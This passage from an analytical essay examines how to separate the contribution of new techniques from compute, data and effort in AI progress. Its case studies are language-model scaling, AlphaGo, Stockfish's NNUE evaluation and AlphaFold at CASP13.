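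A reader of Byrnes's article raised a good objection. The regression includes many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, it should show no progress in methods, whatever had happened to LSTMs. That would be right if dates and compute varied independently, but they mostly rose together. Ho and colleagues also fitted one set of exponents to both recurrent networks and transformers, so the yearly trend could easily include some of the transformer's growing advantage. They tried to check the trend without transformers, but the remaining data were too noisy to show anything.

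Another reader listed 15 newer techniques that the experiments had omitted. A member of Gundlach's team answered that these came after the regression's data end in mid-2023. Models trained to reason at length before they answer also came after that date. Anson Ho, who led the regression study, has largely accepted the criticism of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes, and that better data might account for most progress in software.

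### How much of the credit belongs to data

Neither the regression nor the experiments measured the quality of the training text. The regression attributes any improvement that the date predicts to better methods, even if it came from better text. In the experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge objected to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", arguing that much of it comes from better data. Better methods and better data are hard to separate in practice. Millidge notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, began to work on language models partly because better data had made them good enough to succeed sometimes.

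Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim with a crossed design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They trained models from scratch on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to $10^{19}$ operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets, mostly multiple choice. They couldn't use the loss because it depends on the text a model was trained on.

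At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 text, OpenWebText, held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text, UltraFineWeb, draws on a much larger web crawl, which its makers filtered with a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

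Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. A fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each text collection explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But if the gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to 44 times over six years. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over the same period. An additive formula can fit most of a table well and still be wrong for the newest recipe combined with the newest text, which is the combination that matters for dividing the credit. They also trained each combination only once.

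Shapley's rule can divide the joint gain if the analyst works with logarithms, so that contributions multiply. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, the newer recipe multiplies the result by 3.7 when it is added first and by $15/12=1.25$ when it is added last. The square root of the product of these two factors is about 2.2. The same calculation for the newer text, which contributes a factor of 12 when added first and about 4 when added last, gives roughly 7. Data therefore gets 72% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. That supports Patel and Han's headline, but a developer who already has the 2025 text would gain only 25% from the newer recipe.

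The result also depends on the test questions. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might well have ranked the collections differently. Byrnes argues that better training text should hardly affect the loss on a fixed set of passages, which is the measure behind the factor of 22,000. If so, Patel and Han have mostly measured progress that the regression missed, and their factor of 12 can't simply account for the gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

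Patel and Han themselves warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many design changes keep training stable or save memory, which makes very large training runs possible. Those changes get almost no credit in a comparison at $10^{19}$ operations, because the older recipes still work at that size.

Better filtering, by contrast, may help less as compute grows. A small network can't learn from much text, so it benefits from having the poor text removed. A large one can learn from far more, and strict filtering may leave so little that it has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If that holds for the largest models, the transformer's advantage grows with compute while the advantage of filtered text shrinks, and data's lead at $10^{19}$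 operations could disappear at the amounts of compute that leading companies use.

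## Adjusting a field's past trend: AlphaGo and the comparison with chess

Ablations and crossed designs require access to the systems themselves, or the money to rebuild them. An analyst who has only a field's past results can use a rougher procedure. Take the field's earlier rate of progress, work out what the extra compute, data and effort should have added, and subtract both from the improvement. Whatever is left is a candidate for the technique's share:

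$$R=\Delta P-rt-b_{\text{compute}}-b_{\text{data}}-b_{\text{effort}}.$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the improvement over $t$ years, $r$ is the earlier yearly rate, and each $b$ is the number of points that an unusual increase in that resource should have added. Dividing $R$ by $r$ gives the number of years ahead of schedule, which is AI Impacts' jump in years after these deductions.

Only unusual increases in hardware or other inputs justify adjusting the past trend, because the trend already includes the effect of ordinary ones. Go programmers bought faster computers every few years, so an analyst who subtracts the trend and then the effect of all hardware growth counts some of that effect twice.

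An analyst can estimate the effect of compute by giving an old program more of it. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the chess program Stockfish, includes two such tests. Eight times as much thinking time added 218 Elo points in games that started with a minute per player, and about 390 in games that started with ten seconds. The gain from extra compute therefore depends on how much the program already has. This method also measures the effect of compute without the new technique, so any interaction between the two ends up in the remainder, the part of the jump left after subtracting the effect of compute.

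No experiment can measure the effect of effort in the same way, because nobody can rerun a field's history with twice as many programmers. Analysts usually guess the effect or leave it out. Leaving it out assumes that effort had no effect, so any gains from the extra people are credited to the technique. The same goes for undisclosed data, better tuning, faulty ratings and a wrong value of $r$. The remainder includes everything the analyst failed to measure, so it is only a candidate.

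Adjusting for compute alone can change how large a jump looks. Early in 2017 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, extrapolated recent progress in programs that learn to play Atari video games. On the usual scale, random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100. The best median score across games had been about 150 in 2016, and Brundage forecast 300 to 500 by the end of 2017. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that a system called Ape-X reached 434, so the forecast was right. But Ape-X used far more compute and game experience than the 2016 systems, and the best score with comparable resources was 223. The rise was therefore 284 points without adjustment but only 73 with comparable resources. Extra compute doesn't explain all of the other 211 points, because Ape-X also had a new way of spreading its learning over many machines.

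### AlphaGo's ratings by component and by hardware

AlphaGo is a harder case because compute, data, effort and technique all changed at once. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80. The best Go programs before AlphaGo used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations and evaluates them with *rollouts*, which are fast, partly random games played to the end.

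Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, kept this search and added deep convolutional networks, which had already worked well on photographs. The networks received the board as a 19×19 image. A *policy network* was trained on 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves. A *value network* was trained to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different game AlphaGo's networks had played against themselves.

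On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Silver and colleagues also rated versions with parts missing, on an Elo scale where 230 points correspond to roughly one amateur rank, or *dan*:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
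| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program | 1,929 |

The two networks together add 1,433 points to DeepMind's own search program. Without them, that program was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so the networks put DeepMind only 961 points ahead of the field. A trend adjustment should start from the 961 points because it concerns the field's record, whereas the 1,433 points come from an ablation that measures the gain over DeepMind's private baseline.

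The effect of run-time compute appears in a second set of ratings, for the full program with two seconds per move:

| Graphics processors | Ordinary processors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

The second graphics processor added 557 points, more than the next 278 combined, probably because two large networks had been competing for one chip. That first gain therefore reflects a bottleneck more than the value of compute in general. From two processors to 280, the gain was about 60 points per doubling.

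### Brundage's adjustments

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in October 2015, and Silver and colleagues wrote that experts had thought this at least a decade away. Early in 2016, before AlphaGo played the much stronger Lee Sedol, Brundage argued that the surprise came partly from an unfair comparison, because earlier Go programs came from very small teams using modest machines, while AlphaGo had a large team and a large cluster. He proposed keeping separate records for small and large budgets, which would make AlphaGo's result the first serious record in the large-budget category, which nobody had tried before.

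The biggest adjustment was for hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used more computing power than had been reported for any earlier Go program, and Brundage pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 Elo, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's. Brundage thought AlphaGo was probably still better than older programs on equivalent hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison suggested.

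The ratings allow a rough check of how much AlphaGo's lead depended on hardware. The 176-processor version of AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 1,211 points, 250 of which came from using more than one machine. With only one graphics processor, AlphaGo still led, but by only 252 points. Nobody measured how strong Crazy Stone would have been on DeepMind's cluster, which a matched comparison would also require.

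The adjustments for data and effort are vaguer. AlphaGo had learned from many human games played on the KGS Go server, and Brundage wrote that nobody could tell how much it depended on them until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two working on Go at Facebook, and the team's leaders, David Silver and Aja Huang, had years of experience with Go programs. Brundage took this as a reason to be somewhat less impressed, but didn't try to estimate the effect in Elo points.

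Brundage also noticed that progress was already speeding up. Facebook's program darkforest used neural networks and had reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. An experimental version of the commercial program Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also with neural networks. An analyst who extrapolates only from the older programs would give AlphaGo credit for progress that its rivals were making with the same imported technique. But the rivals' networks were much weaker than AlphaGo's. Silver and colleagues report that, playing without search, their network won 85% of its games against the open-source program Pachi, while the best earlier network won 11%.

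Expert surprise is poor evidence of a jump. Brundage cites the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. The prediction was close, though progress then slowed and Yamashita might have given a later date if asked again in 2014. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the raw trend, and that nobody had modelled the adjusted trend well enough to say whether AlphaGo had departed from it.

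### What AlphaGo Zero settled

Some of these questions had answers by October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Training on human games was evidently not necessary to reach that level of play.

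Later versions of AlphaGo also used fewer chips during play. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 graphics processors, the one that beat Lee Sedol on 48 of Google's own AI chips, and AlphaGo Zero on four. The chips were not equally fast, so compute fell less than the chip count, but the hardware's rated power consumption also fell steeply. Silver and Hassabis credit the algorithm for most of the improvement.

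The comparison leaves out training compute, the obvious rival explanation. AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games against itself, so computation replaced human data. The program also still relied on search, since its network rated 3,055 Elo without lookahead and 5,185 with it. Adjusting for run-time compute by counting only chips would miss how much more each chip added to playing strength once the network guiding the search had improved.

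### Christiano's arithmetic

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI, discussed AlphaGo in a long written debate about whether AI will improve gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano expected mostly gradual progress and tried to show that AlphaGo departed from it less than people thought.

The first attempt measured progress in stones, the free moves that a weaker Go player receives as a handicap. One stone is worth about one amateur rank. Christiano put the rate of improvement from 1980 to 2015 at one stone a year, and the best programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 dan. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to run-time compute. By this measure, it was roughly on schedule. AlphaGo Zero then added about eight more stones. Christiano estimated that this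 put Go seven to ten stones ahead of trend, attributed about three stones to compute, and suggested that AlphaGo Zero was six years ahead of schedule, or five years ahead of the nearest competition.

Yudkowsky replied that Elo was the obvious measure, and Christiano redid the sum. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 Elo above the programs of 2012, and the old rate was more like 200 Elo a year:

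$$\frac{3200}{200}=16\ \text{years of progress},\qquad 16-5=11\ \text{years ahead of schedule}.$$

At least two of the 11 years came from run-time hardware, which leaves at most nine. Christiano also thought that ratings from self-play overstate differences at the top, since a program may learn to exploit the weaknesses of its earlier versions. Adjusting for this gave a range of seven to nine years. In a later edit, Christiano gave a best guess of ten years and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

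The estimate had doubled in one conversation although AlphaGo's games were the same, and changing the assumed rate of past progress easily moves it further. At DeepMind's exchange rate, one stone a year is 230 Elo, not 200, which cuts the lead before any hardware adjustment from 11 years to 8.9. A past rate of 150 Elo a year would raise it to 16.3 years. The early part of the trend can't narrow this range much because the data are poor. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) cites a warning from the Go programmer David Fotland that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings.

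The estimate also depends on which programs mark the start and end of the jump. Christiano spoke of AlphaZero, the later program that learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, but his figures match AlphaGo Zero. *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a discussion on a Go forum, lists DeepMind's ratings as 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and about 4,500 for AlphaZero. Using AlphaZero would remove about three and a half years. The starting point may also differ, because 3,200 points is close to the 3,256 between AlphaGo Zero and the version of Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested in 2015. If we count from that version, the same gain took only two years, and Go was about 14 years ahead of schedule.

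Nine years is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with an error of several years either way. It includes more than the technique's contribution, because Christiano subtracted run-time hardware but not training compute, and made no separate deduction for the size of DeepMind's team, despite saying that the first AlphaGo took much more engineering effort than any earlier Go project.

### Yudkowsky's objections

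Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in Go by handicap stones, because someone who already knows the outcome can try one measure after another until the curve looks smooth. He asked what the history of chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. Going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap, whatever its size in stones. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had been 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow test conditions.

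Christiano answered that a "stone" here was only a name for a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph of past progress was older than AlphaGo, so nobody could have drawn it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. The second reply is a good one, because publishing the measure and the trend before the jump is the best protection against hindsight. But Yudkowsky's suspicion was still fair, because the graph fixed only the old rate. Christiano chose the starting programs, the conversion between scales and the deduction for compute after AlphaGo, and the switch to Elo raised the answer considerably.

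The other, more general objection was that a measure of output can follow a smooth trend even if the inventions behind it don't arrive smoothly, and that an unfinished invention may add nothing to the measure. Yudkowsky gave the example of an artificial bacterium that reproduces itself. A laboratory with 95% of the technology to build one does not get 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He also cited human ancestors. Chimpanzees have much of what humans have, but their achievements don't form the lower part of a curve that leads steadily to human industry.

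Christiano's answer was that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up, so an observer can track both and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old. Go partly fits this pattern. Neural networks that lost nine games in ten to Pachi were visible precursors, but they don't appear in the record, which shows only the strongest program. An analyst who tracked the networks separately would have had some warning, but not much, because they went from losing to Pachi to beating every program within about a year.

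### Little investment in Go

Christiano attributed the size of the jump to how very little people had invested in Go programs. When a well-funded team enters a neglected field, the easy improvements are still available, whereas in a crowded field people have already found most of them and a new technique has to compete with years of careful work.

One reader objected that this depends on how the analyst defines a field. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded when the Wright brothers started, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was not. The same reader suggested that causation may run the other way, because people crowd into fields where many small improvements are available and avoid those where progress needs a rare large one.

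But Christiano's explanation does predict that the jump should be smaller if a similar technique enters a crowded field. Chess was the natural test, and in 2021 neither he nor Yudkowsky knew the result. Yudkowsky expected some jump from the Alpha programs but had no strong opinion about its size. Christiano thought the first ratings for programs with neural networks were just coming in, and wanted to wait until programmers had refined the networks.

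### A neural evaluation from shogi

AlphaGo's methods were first applied to chess in December 2017, when DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the rest. That is a lead of about 100 Elo, a tenth of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, also disputed the match conditions. In a complaint reposted by Pineta in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, he said that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless.

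Stockfish then improved by ordinary means. According to the Stockfish team, version 11 was 150 Elo stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. In October 2019 Stockfish won back the main computer chess championship from Leela, a program that uses a neural network, without using one itself.

The imported technique that changed Stockfish came from shogi. Stockfish examines millions of positions and needs a quick estimate of who is ahead in each. Experts had built the formula for this estimate by hand from concepts such as king safety, and had tuned it over many years. NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", replaces that formula with a small network and leaves the search in place. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi programs, some of which had borrowed their search from Stockfish. Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish in 2019,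 and the developers merged it into the main program in August 2020.

The name describes what makes it practical. A move changes only one or two pieces, so the program recalculates only the affected part of the network and can run on an ordinary processor. In a 2023 test reported in *Useful data*, switching this feature off cut Stockfish's speed by 46% and its rating by about 68 points. Much of what was imported into chess was therefore a way to run a network with less computation.

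Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the results of two large matches between the new evaluation and the old one:

| Time per player | Threads | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s, plus 0.1 s a move | 1 | 60,000 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 s, plus 0.2 s a move | 8 | 40,000 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

These are good matched comparisons. Both sides had the same search and the same time, so the results reflect the network's slowness, and there were enough games that luck had little effect. The matches don't account for NNUE's training, which used millions of positions that a chess program had already evaluated. At the shorter time limit, eight times as much thinking time had added about 390 points, so the first NNUE's gain was roughly equivalent to that from 1.6 times the run-time compute.

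Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September 2020. A test quoted in Steppenwolf's forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* put a late development version 130 points above Stockfish 11. The Stockfish team credited NNUE "and associated tuning of the engine as a whole". About 90 of the 130 points are consistent with the matches that changed only the evaluation, which leaves roughly 40 for the tuning and the developers' other improvements since January. An analyst who had only the two release dates would have attributed all 130 to the network.

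### The size of the jump in chess

Computer Chess Index (2026), a small independent project, has rated every release since version 8 on the same processor, which removes faster hardware from the trend. Its ratings at three time limits give these results:

| | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain, version 8 to version 11 | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| Gain from version 11 to version 12 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
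| Gain expected from the trend in that time | 24 | 20 | 25 |
| Years ahead of trend at version 12 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Years ahead of trend at version 14.1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

So chess did jump, with Stockfish gaining 3.5 to 7 times as much as the trend predicted for those seven and a half months. The last row runs to October 2021, following Christiano's suggestion to wait for a refined version.

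An analyst could easily have made the jump disappear by choosing a different trend. When it released version 14, the Stockfish team wrote that the program had gained about 80 Elo a year over five years. That average includes the gain from NNUE, so part of the jump is already in the baseline, and the 130 points of Stockfish 12 put it only about a year ahead of the trend. The 150 points that Stockfish gained after its loss to AlphaZero are also easy to misread. They come to 75 a year if counted from the match in December 2017, but the version that lost dated from November 2016, so the rate was 47 a year.

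Stockfish also had unusual resources before 2020. Its developers test each proposed change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers. In 2019 one volunteer, Bojun Guo, connected a whole data centre, and at its peak the testing system had 17,466 processor cores playing 25,600 games a minute. If this sped up progress before 2020, the expected gain in the table is too high and the estimated jump from NNUE is slightly too small.

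Progress stayed fast for a little over a year after the import, at 66 to 106 Elo a year depending on the time limit, but these later gains had several causes. The network for version 14 was larger and was trained on billions of positions, many of them evaluated by the Leela project's much bigger network. A new training program used graphics processors and could produce a good network in a couple of hours. Crediting all of these later gains to NNUE would be the same mistake as crediting AlphaGo Zero's whole lead to the convolutional network.

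From late 2021 to January 2026, the pace fell to between 11 and 25 Elo a year, lower than before NNUE. In 2023, developers removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 points for the latest version, 19, which has a redesigned network trained on hundreds of billions of positions.

Some of that slowdown is probably an artefact of the Elo scale. Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, so as programs approach it they draw more and the Elo differences shrink. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 from fairly even openings. The newer version led by 108 Elo points with ten seconds per player, but by only 72 with a minute. However, its advantage in compute grew with thinking time. The developers found that the older version needed about 6 times as much time to match it in the fast games and 16 times as much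 in the slower ones.

### Comparing the two games

Economists call this kind of reasoning *difference-in-differences*. The first difference is within each field, between what happened and what its own trend predicted. The second is between the fields:

$$D=(\Delta P_{\text{Go}}-r_{\text{Go}}t_{\text{Go}})-(\Delta P_{\text{chess}}-r_{\text{chess}}t_{\text{chess}}).$$

Subtracting one field's surprise from the other's removes the effect of any cause that affected both equally. The remainder depends on what the two fields did not share. Chess can serve in two roles in this comparison.

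Chess can serve as a control for Go in this period because Stockfish did not yet use a neural network. Between January 2016 and February 2018, Stockfish gained about 127 to 147 Elo on fixed hardware. Over nearly the same period, DeepMind's Go programs gained 2,041 Elo between the match with Fan Hui and AlphaGo Zero. General progress in programming board games can't explain that difference. But the comparison captures the effect of everything DeepMind brought to Go, not just the networks.

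After 2020 chess was a treated field, so comparing it with Go tests Christiano's explanation. Go was about nine years ahead of its trend after the deduction for run-time hardware, and chess was 1.6 to 5.6 years ahead. Christiano predicted that Go would be further ahead, and it was, by roughly three to seven years. Attributing that difference to neglect requires several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

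One assumption is that each field would have kept improving at its old rate without the imported technique. That is fairly safe for Stockfish over seven months but much less safe for Go over five years, since the older Go methods had slowed down before 2015 and might have slowed further. If they would have, the networks contributed more than the calculation suggests.

The two imports also differed in technique and scale, which the comparison ignores. NNUE is a small network that only evaluates positions, and it fits inside Stockfish's existing search. AlphaGo's networks were far larger, chose moves as well as evaluating positions, and ran on special chips. AlphaZero is a closer match because DeepMind used one algorithm for both games, and the contrast is even greater there. Its lead was about 100 Elo in chess and more than 2,500 over Crazy Stone in Go.

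The comparison also depends on how much room each program had left to improve. A program already close to perfect play can't gain 3,000 Elo by any means. Converting both jumps into years of past progress helps a little, because it compares each game with its own history, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. If draws were already holding Stockfish's rating down in 2020, the Elo gain understates the improvement in chess, and some of the difference between the games comes from how it was measured. A fairer unit might be how many times more thinking time the old program needs to match the new one, but nobody seems to have measured this for Crazy Stone and AlphaGo.

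The most serious problem is that chess programmers had a good handcrafted formula for judging positions, while Go programmers had never found one. Silver and colleagues note that many people thought it couldn't be done. Because the network in chess replaced a formula that already worked and the value network in Go supplied something that was missing, Go could have jumped further than chess even if hundreds of people had been working on it for decades. Neglect and the missing formula would both lead us to expect the same result, and we can't separate them with only two games.

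Progress in chess also depended partly on research in Go. Leela, which supplied training data for Stockfish's later networks, built on AlphaZero, which built on AlphaGo. By 2021, some of the improvement in chess came from Go research, so the figures for Stockfish 12 make a cleaner comparison than those for Stockfish 14.1.

A better test of Christiano's explanation would compare chess programs with each other. *Evolution of a Chess Fish* lists several other programs that adopted NNUE, including Dragon, Scorpio and RubiChess, and notes that many developers had given up trying to catch Stockfish and Leela. If neglect makes jumps larger, the programs that had received the least work should have gained the most from NNUE. This comparison would keep the game, the scale and the technique the same, although the weaker programs would also have had more room to improve.

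## Separating the technique from the organisation that brought it

DeepMind's Go programs beat their trend by nine years, but that gain includes the effect of everything else DeepMind brought to Go along with its neural networks. The effect of a new entrant is hard to separate from that of its method because the two usually arrive together. The entrant also brings engineers who know how to make the method work, software they have already written, a budget for computers, and a habit of running many experiments quickly. There is no record of how the entrant did in the field without the method, or of how others did there with it.

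Three tests can help. If established groups improve when they adopt the method, it has value without the entrant's staff. If the entrant also wins without the method, its success probably has some other cause. If a small outside laboratory can repeat the result from the published description, the entrant's resources weren't needed to reach that level of performance, though they may have been needed to discover the method.

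### AlphaFold's margin in 2018

DeepMind's first AlphaFold suits these tests because 98 groups made blind predictions of the same proteins at CASP13, and many of them later used similar methods. Most of the attention went to proteins with no known similar structure. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) report in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* that AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of 43 such domains, compared with 14 for the next best method.

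Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed, estimated the size of the advance in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He compared it with the average gain in GDT from one contest to the next between CASP10 and CASP12. AlphaFold improved on the best earlier result by about 1.8 times that average, and the second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, improved on it by almost exactly the average.

Zhang's group can serve as a control, much as chess did for Go. It had access to the same growing sequence databases as DeepMind and also used deep learning. If its one step of progress reflects what the field gained in general, about 0.8 of a step is left to be explained by whatever DeepMind did differently. That remainder still includes the effects of both DeepMind's method and its organisation.

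### What the field already had

Most of AlphaFold's method came from academic work of the previous decade. Researchers had learned to predict which amino acids touch by finding positions that change together in an alignment of related protein sequences. About two years before DeepMind entered CASP, Xu's group at the University of Chicago took residual networks (ResNets) from image recognition and applied them to the table of all pairs of positions. AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), calls that work the closest thing the field had to an ImageNet moment.

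A few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, Xu also published a version of his system, RaptorX, that predicted how far apart two amino acids are instead of only whether they touch. AlphaFold used the same idea, and he and DeepMind seem to have had it independently. The contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), write in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that deep learning applied to distances drove the whole field's gains in 2018. An established group at the University of Missouri, which came third of 98, gives the same explanation for its own result in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*.

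*AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), a peer-reviewed letter by AlQuraishi, describes what DeepMind added. RaptorX and AlphaFold both predicted a probability for each range of distances. RaptorX reduced these probabilities to an upper and a lower bound, and an older program searched for a structure that fitted the bounds. AlphaFold turned all the probabilities into a smooth energy function for that one protein, then adjusted the structure step by step to lower the energy. It also subtracted a *reference state*, the distances expected without knowing the protein's sequence. DeepMind's networks were much deeper than earlier ones, and its engineers had found ways to train them on long proteins without running out of memory.

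### An equal advance without a new entrant

According to AlQuraishi, the advance from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large in GDT points as AlphaFold's in 2018, though it started from a lower level. Academic groups made the earlier advance, mainly with the co-evolution methods, so an advance of that size didn't require an organisation like DeepMind.

The comparison also changes the meaning of "1.8 times the usual advance". The usual advance is the average of the gains at CASP11 and CASP12, so if the gain at CASP12 was also about 1.8 times that average, the gain at CASP11 was only about 0.2 times. AlphaFold's advance was then about the same size as the one at CASP12, though enormous compared with the ten years before CASP11, when accuracy hardly rose. AlQuraishi told readers to take the baseline with "a mountainful of salt", partly because the difficulty of the proteins varies from one contest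 to the next. AlphaFold's lead over Zhang's group is better evidence, since it comes from a single contest.

### Half ideas, half engineering

AlQuraishi guessed in 2018 that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas, such as predicting distances and minimising an energy function built from them, and about half from the sophisticated engineering of the neural network. Other groups can easily copy simple ideas once someone has explained them, so AlQuraishi predicted that academic groups would improve substantially "in fairly short order". The 2019 letter gives no fraction and says only that the engineering probably contributed a lot.

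DeepMind's ablations later showed that some of the ideas mattered less than they had seemed to. AlQuraishi had thought that the reference state made a large difference, but Senior and colleagues found that removing it lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy also held up when the distance probabilities were made coarser, until fewer than six distance ranges were left. But removing the distance predictions entirely lowered the average TM-score from about 0.64 to 0.27. AlphaFold depended on accurate distances, which came from both an idea and engineering.

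*Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* (Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports results that allow a closer check. Yang and colleagues took RaptorX's predicted distances for the hardest CASP13 proteins and replaced only the step that turns distances into a structure. This raised the average TM-score from 0.36 to 0.45. AlphaFold scored 0.587 on proteins from the same category, so a better folding step closed about 40% of the gap. The other 60% would then come mostly from better distances, roughly in line with AlQuraishi's guess. But the new folding step wasn't DeepMind's and included other knowledge about proteins, so the split could easily be off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

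### trRosetta and the academic response

Yang and colleagues had done that experiment while building trRosetta, their successor to the CASP13 systems. They worked at Nankai University in China and in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, a leading academic group in the field. Their main source on AlphaFold was a four-page conference abstract, though DeepMind had also given two talks at CASP13 that AlQuraishi considered detailed enough for many groups to reproduce the results. trRosetta therefore tests both whether an established group gains from the method and whether outsiders can repeat the result.

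They compared versions of trRosetta with the CASP13 entries on 31 domains:

| System | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| Zhang's server | 0.491 |
| trRosetta, basic network, distances only | 0.537 |
| AlphaFold | 0.587 |
| trRosetta, full network, distances only | 0.592 |
| trRosetta, full network, distances and orientations | 0.625 |

The basic version used predicted distances and energy minimisation with few refinements, and it closed almost half the gap between Zhang's server and AlphaFold. Better training and a better choice of related sequences closed the rest. The last row adds the angles at which pairs of amino acids face each other, an idea that owed little to DeepMind. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, a review, notes that researchers had known for years that energy functions work better when they include orientations as well as distances.

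Yang and colleagues did this without DeepMind's resources. They trained five networks for about nine days each on a single graphics processor, or about 45 processor-days in total. DeepMind trained each of its networks for about five days on eight processors and averaged the distances from four of them, which together took about 160 processor-days, though the chips may have differed in speed. trRosetta also learned from about half as many training examples, and its network had 61 residual blocks against AlphaFold's 220. Going from 36 blocks to 61 had raised the precision of trRosetta's contact predictions by only 0.6 percentage points, out of a total improvement of 7.6, so much of AlphaFold's depth was probably unnecessary.

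The paper also mentions the laboratory's "relative lack of expertise with deep learning" and credits modern software with making up for it. Within a few years, a free software package may replace the specialist team that a project once needed.

The comparison does favour trRosetta in some ways. AlphaFold's predictions were blind, whereas Yang and colleagues knew which methods had worked and had newer sequence databases. They warn that such tests are no substitute for a blind contest. A preliminary version of trRosetta's successor entered one, CASP14, in 2020 and was among the top automated servers, according to *Improved Protein Structure Prediction Using a New Multi‐Scale Network and Homologous Templates* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The Missouri group also built a new distance predictor for CASP14, inspired by the advances of 2018, according to *Improving protein tertiary structure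 prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*.

AlQuraishi's prediction was right about the first AlphaFold. About thirteen months after the contest, an academic group published a system that matched it, and other groups used the same ideas in 2020. But these groups didn't catch up with DeepMind, which had moved to a new design by then. In Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* (2020), CASP's co-founder John Moult says that on moderately difficult proteins the best of the other teams typically scored 75 out of 100, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90.

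### DeepMind without the method

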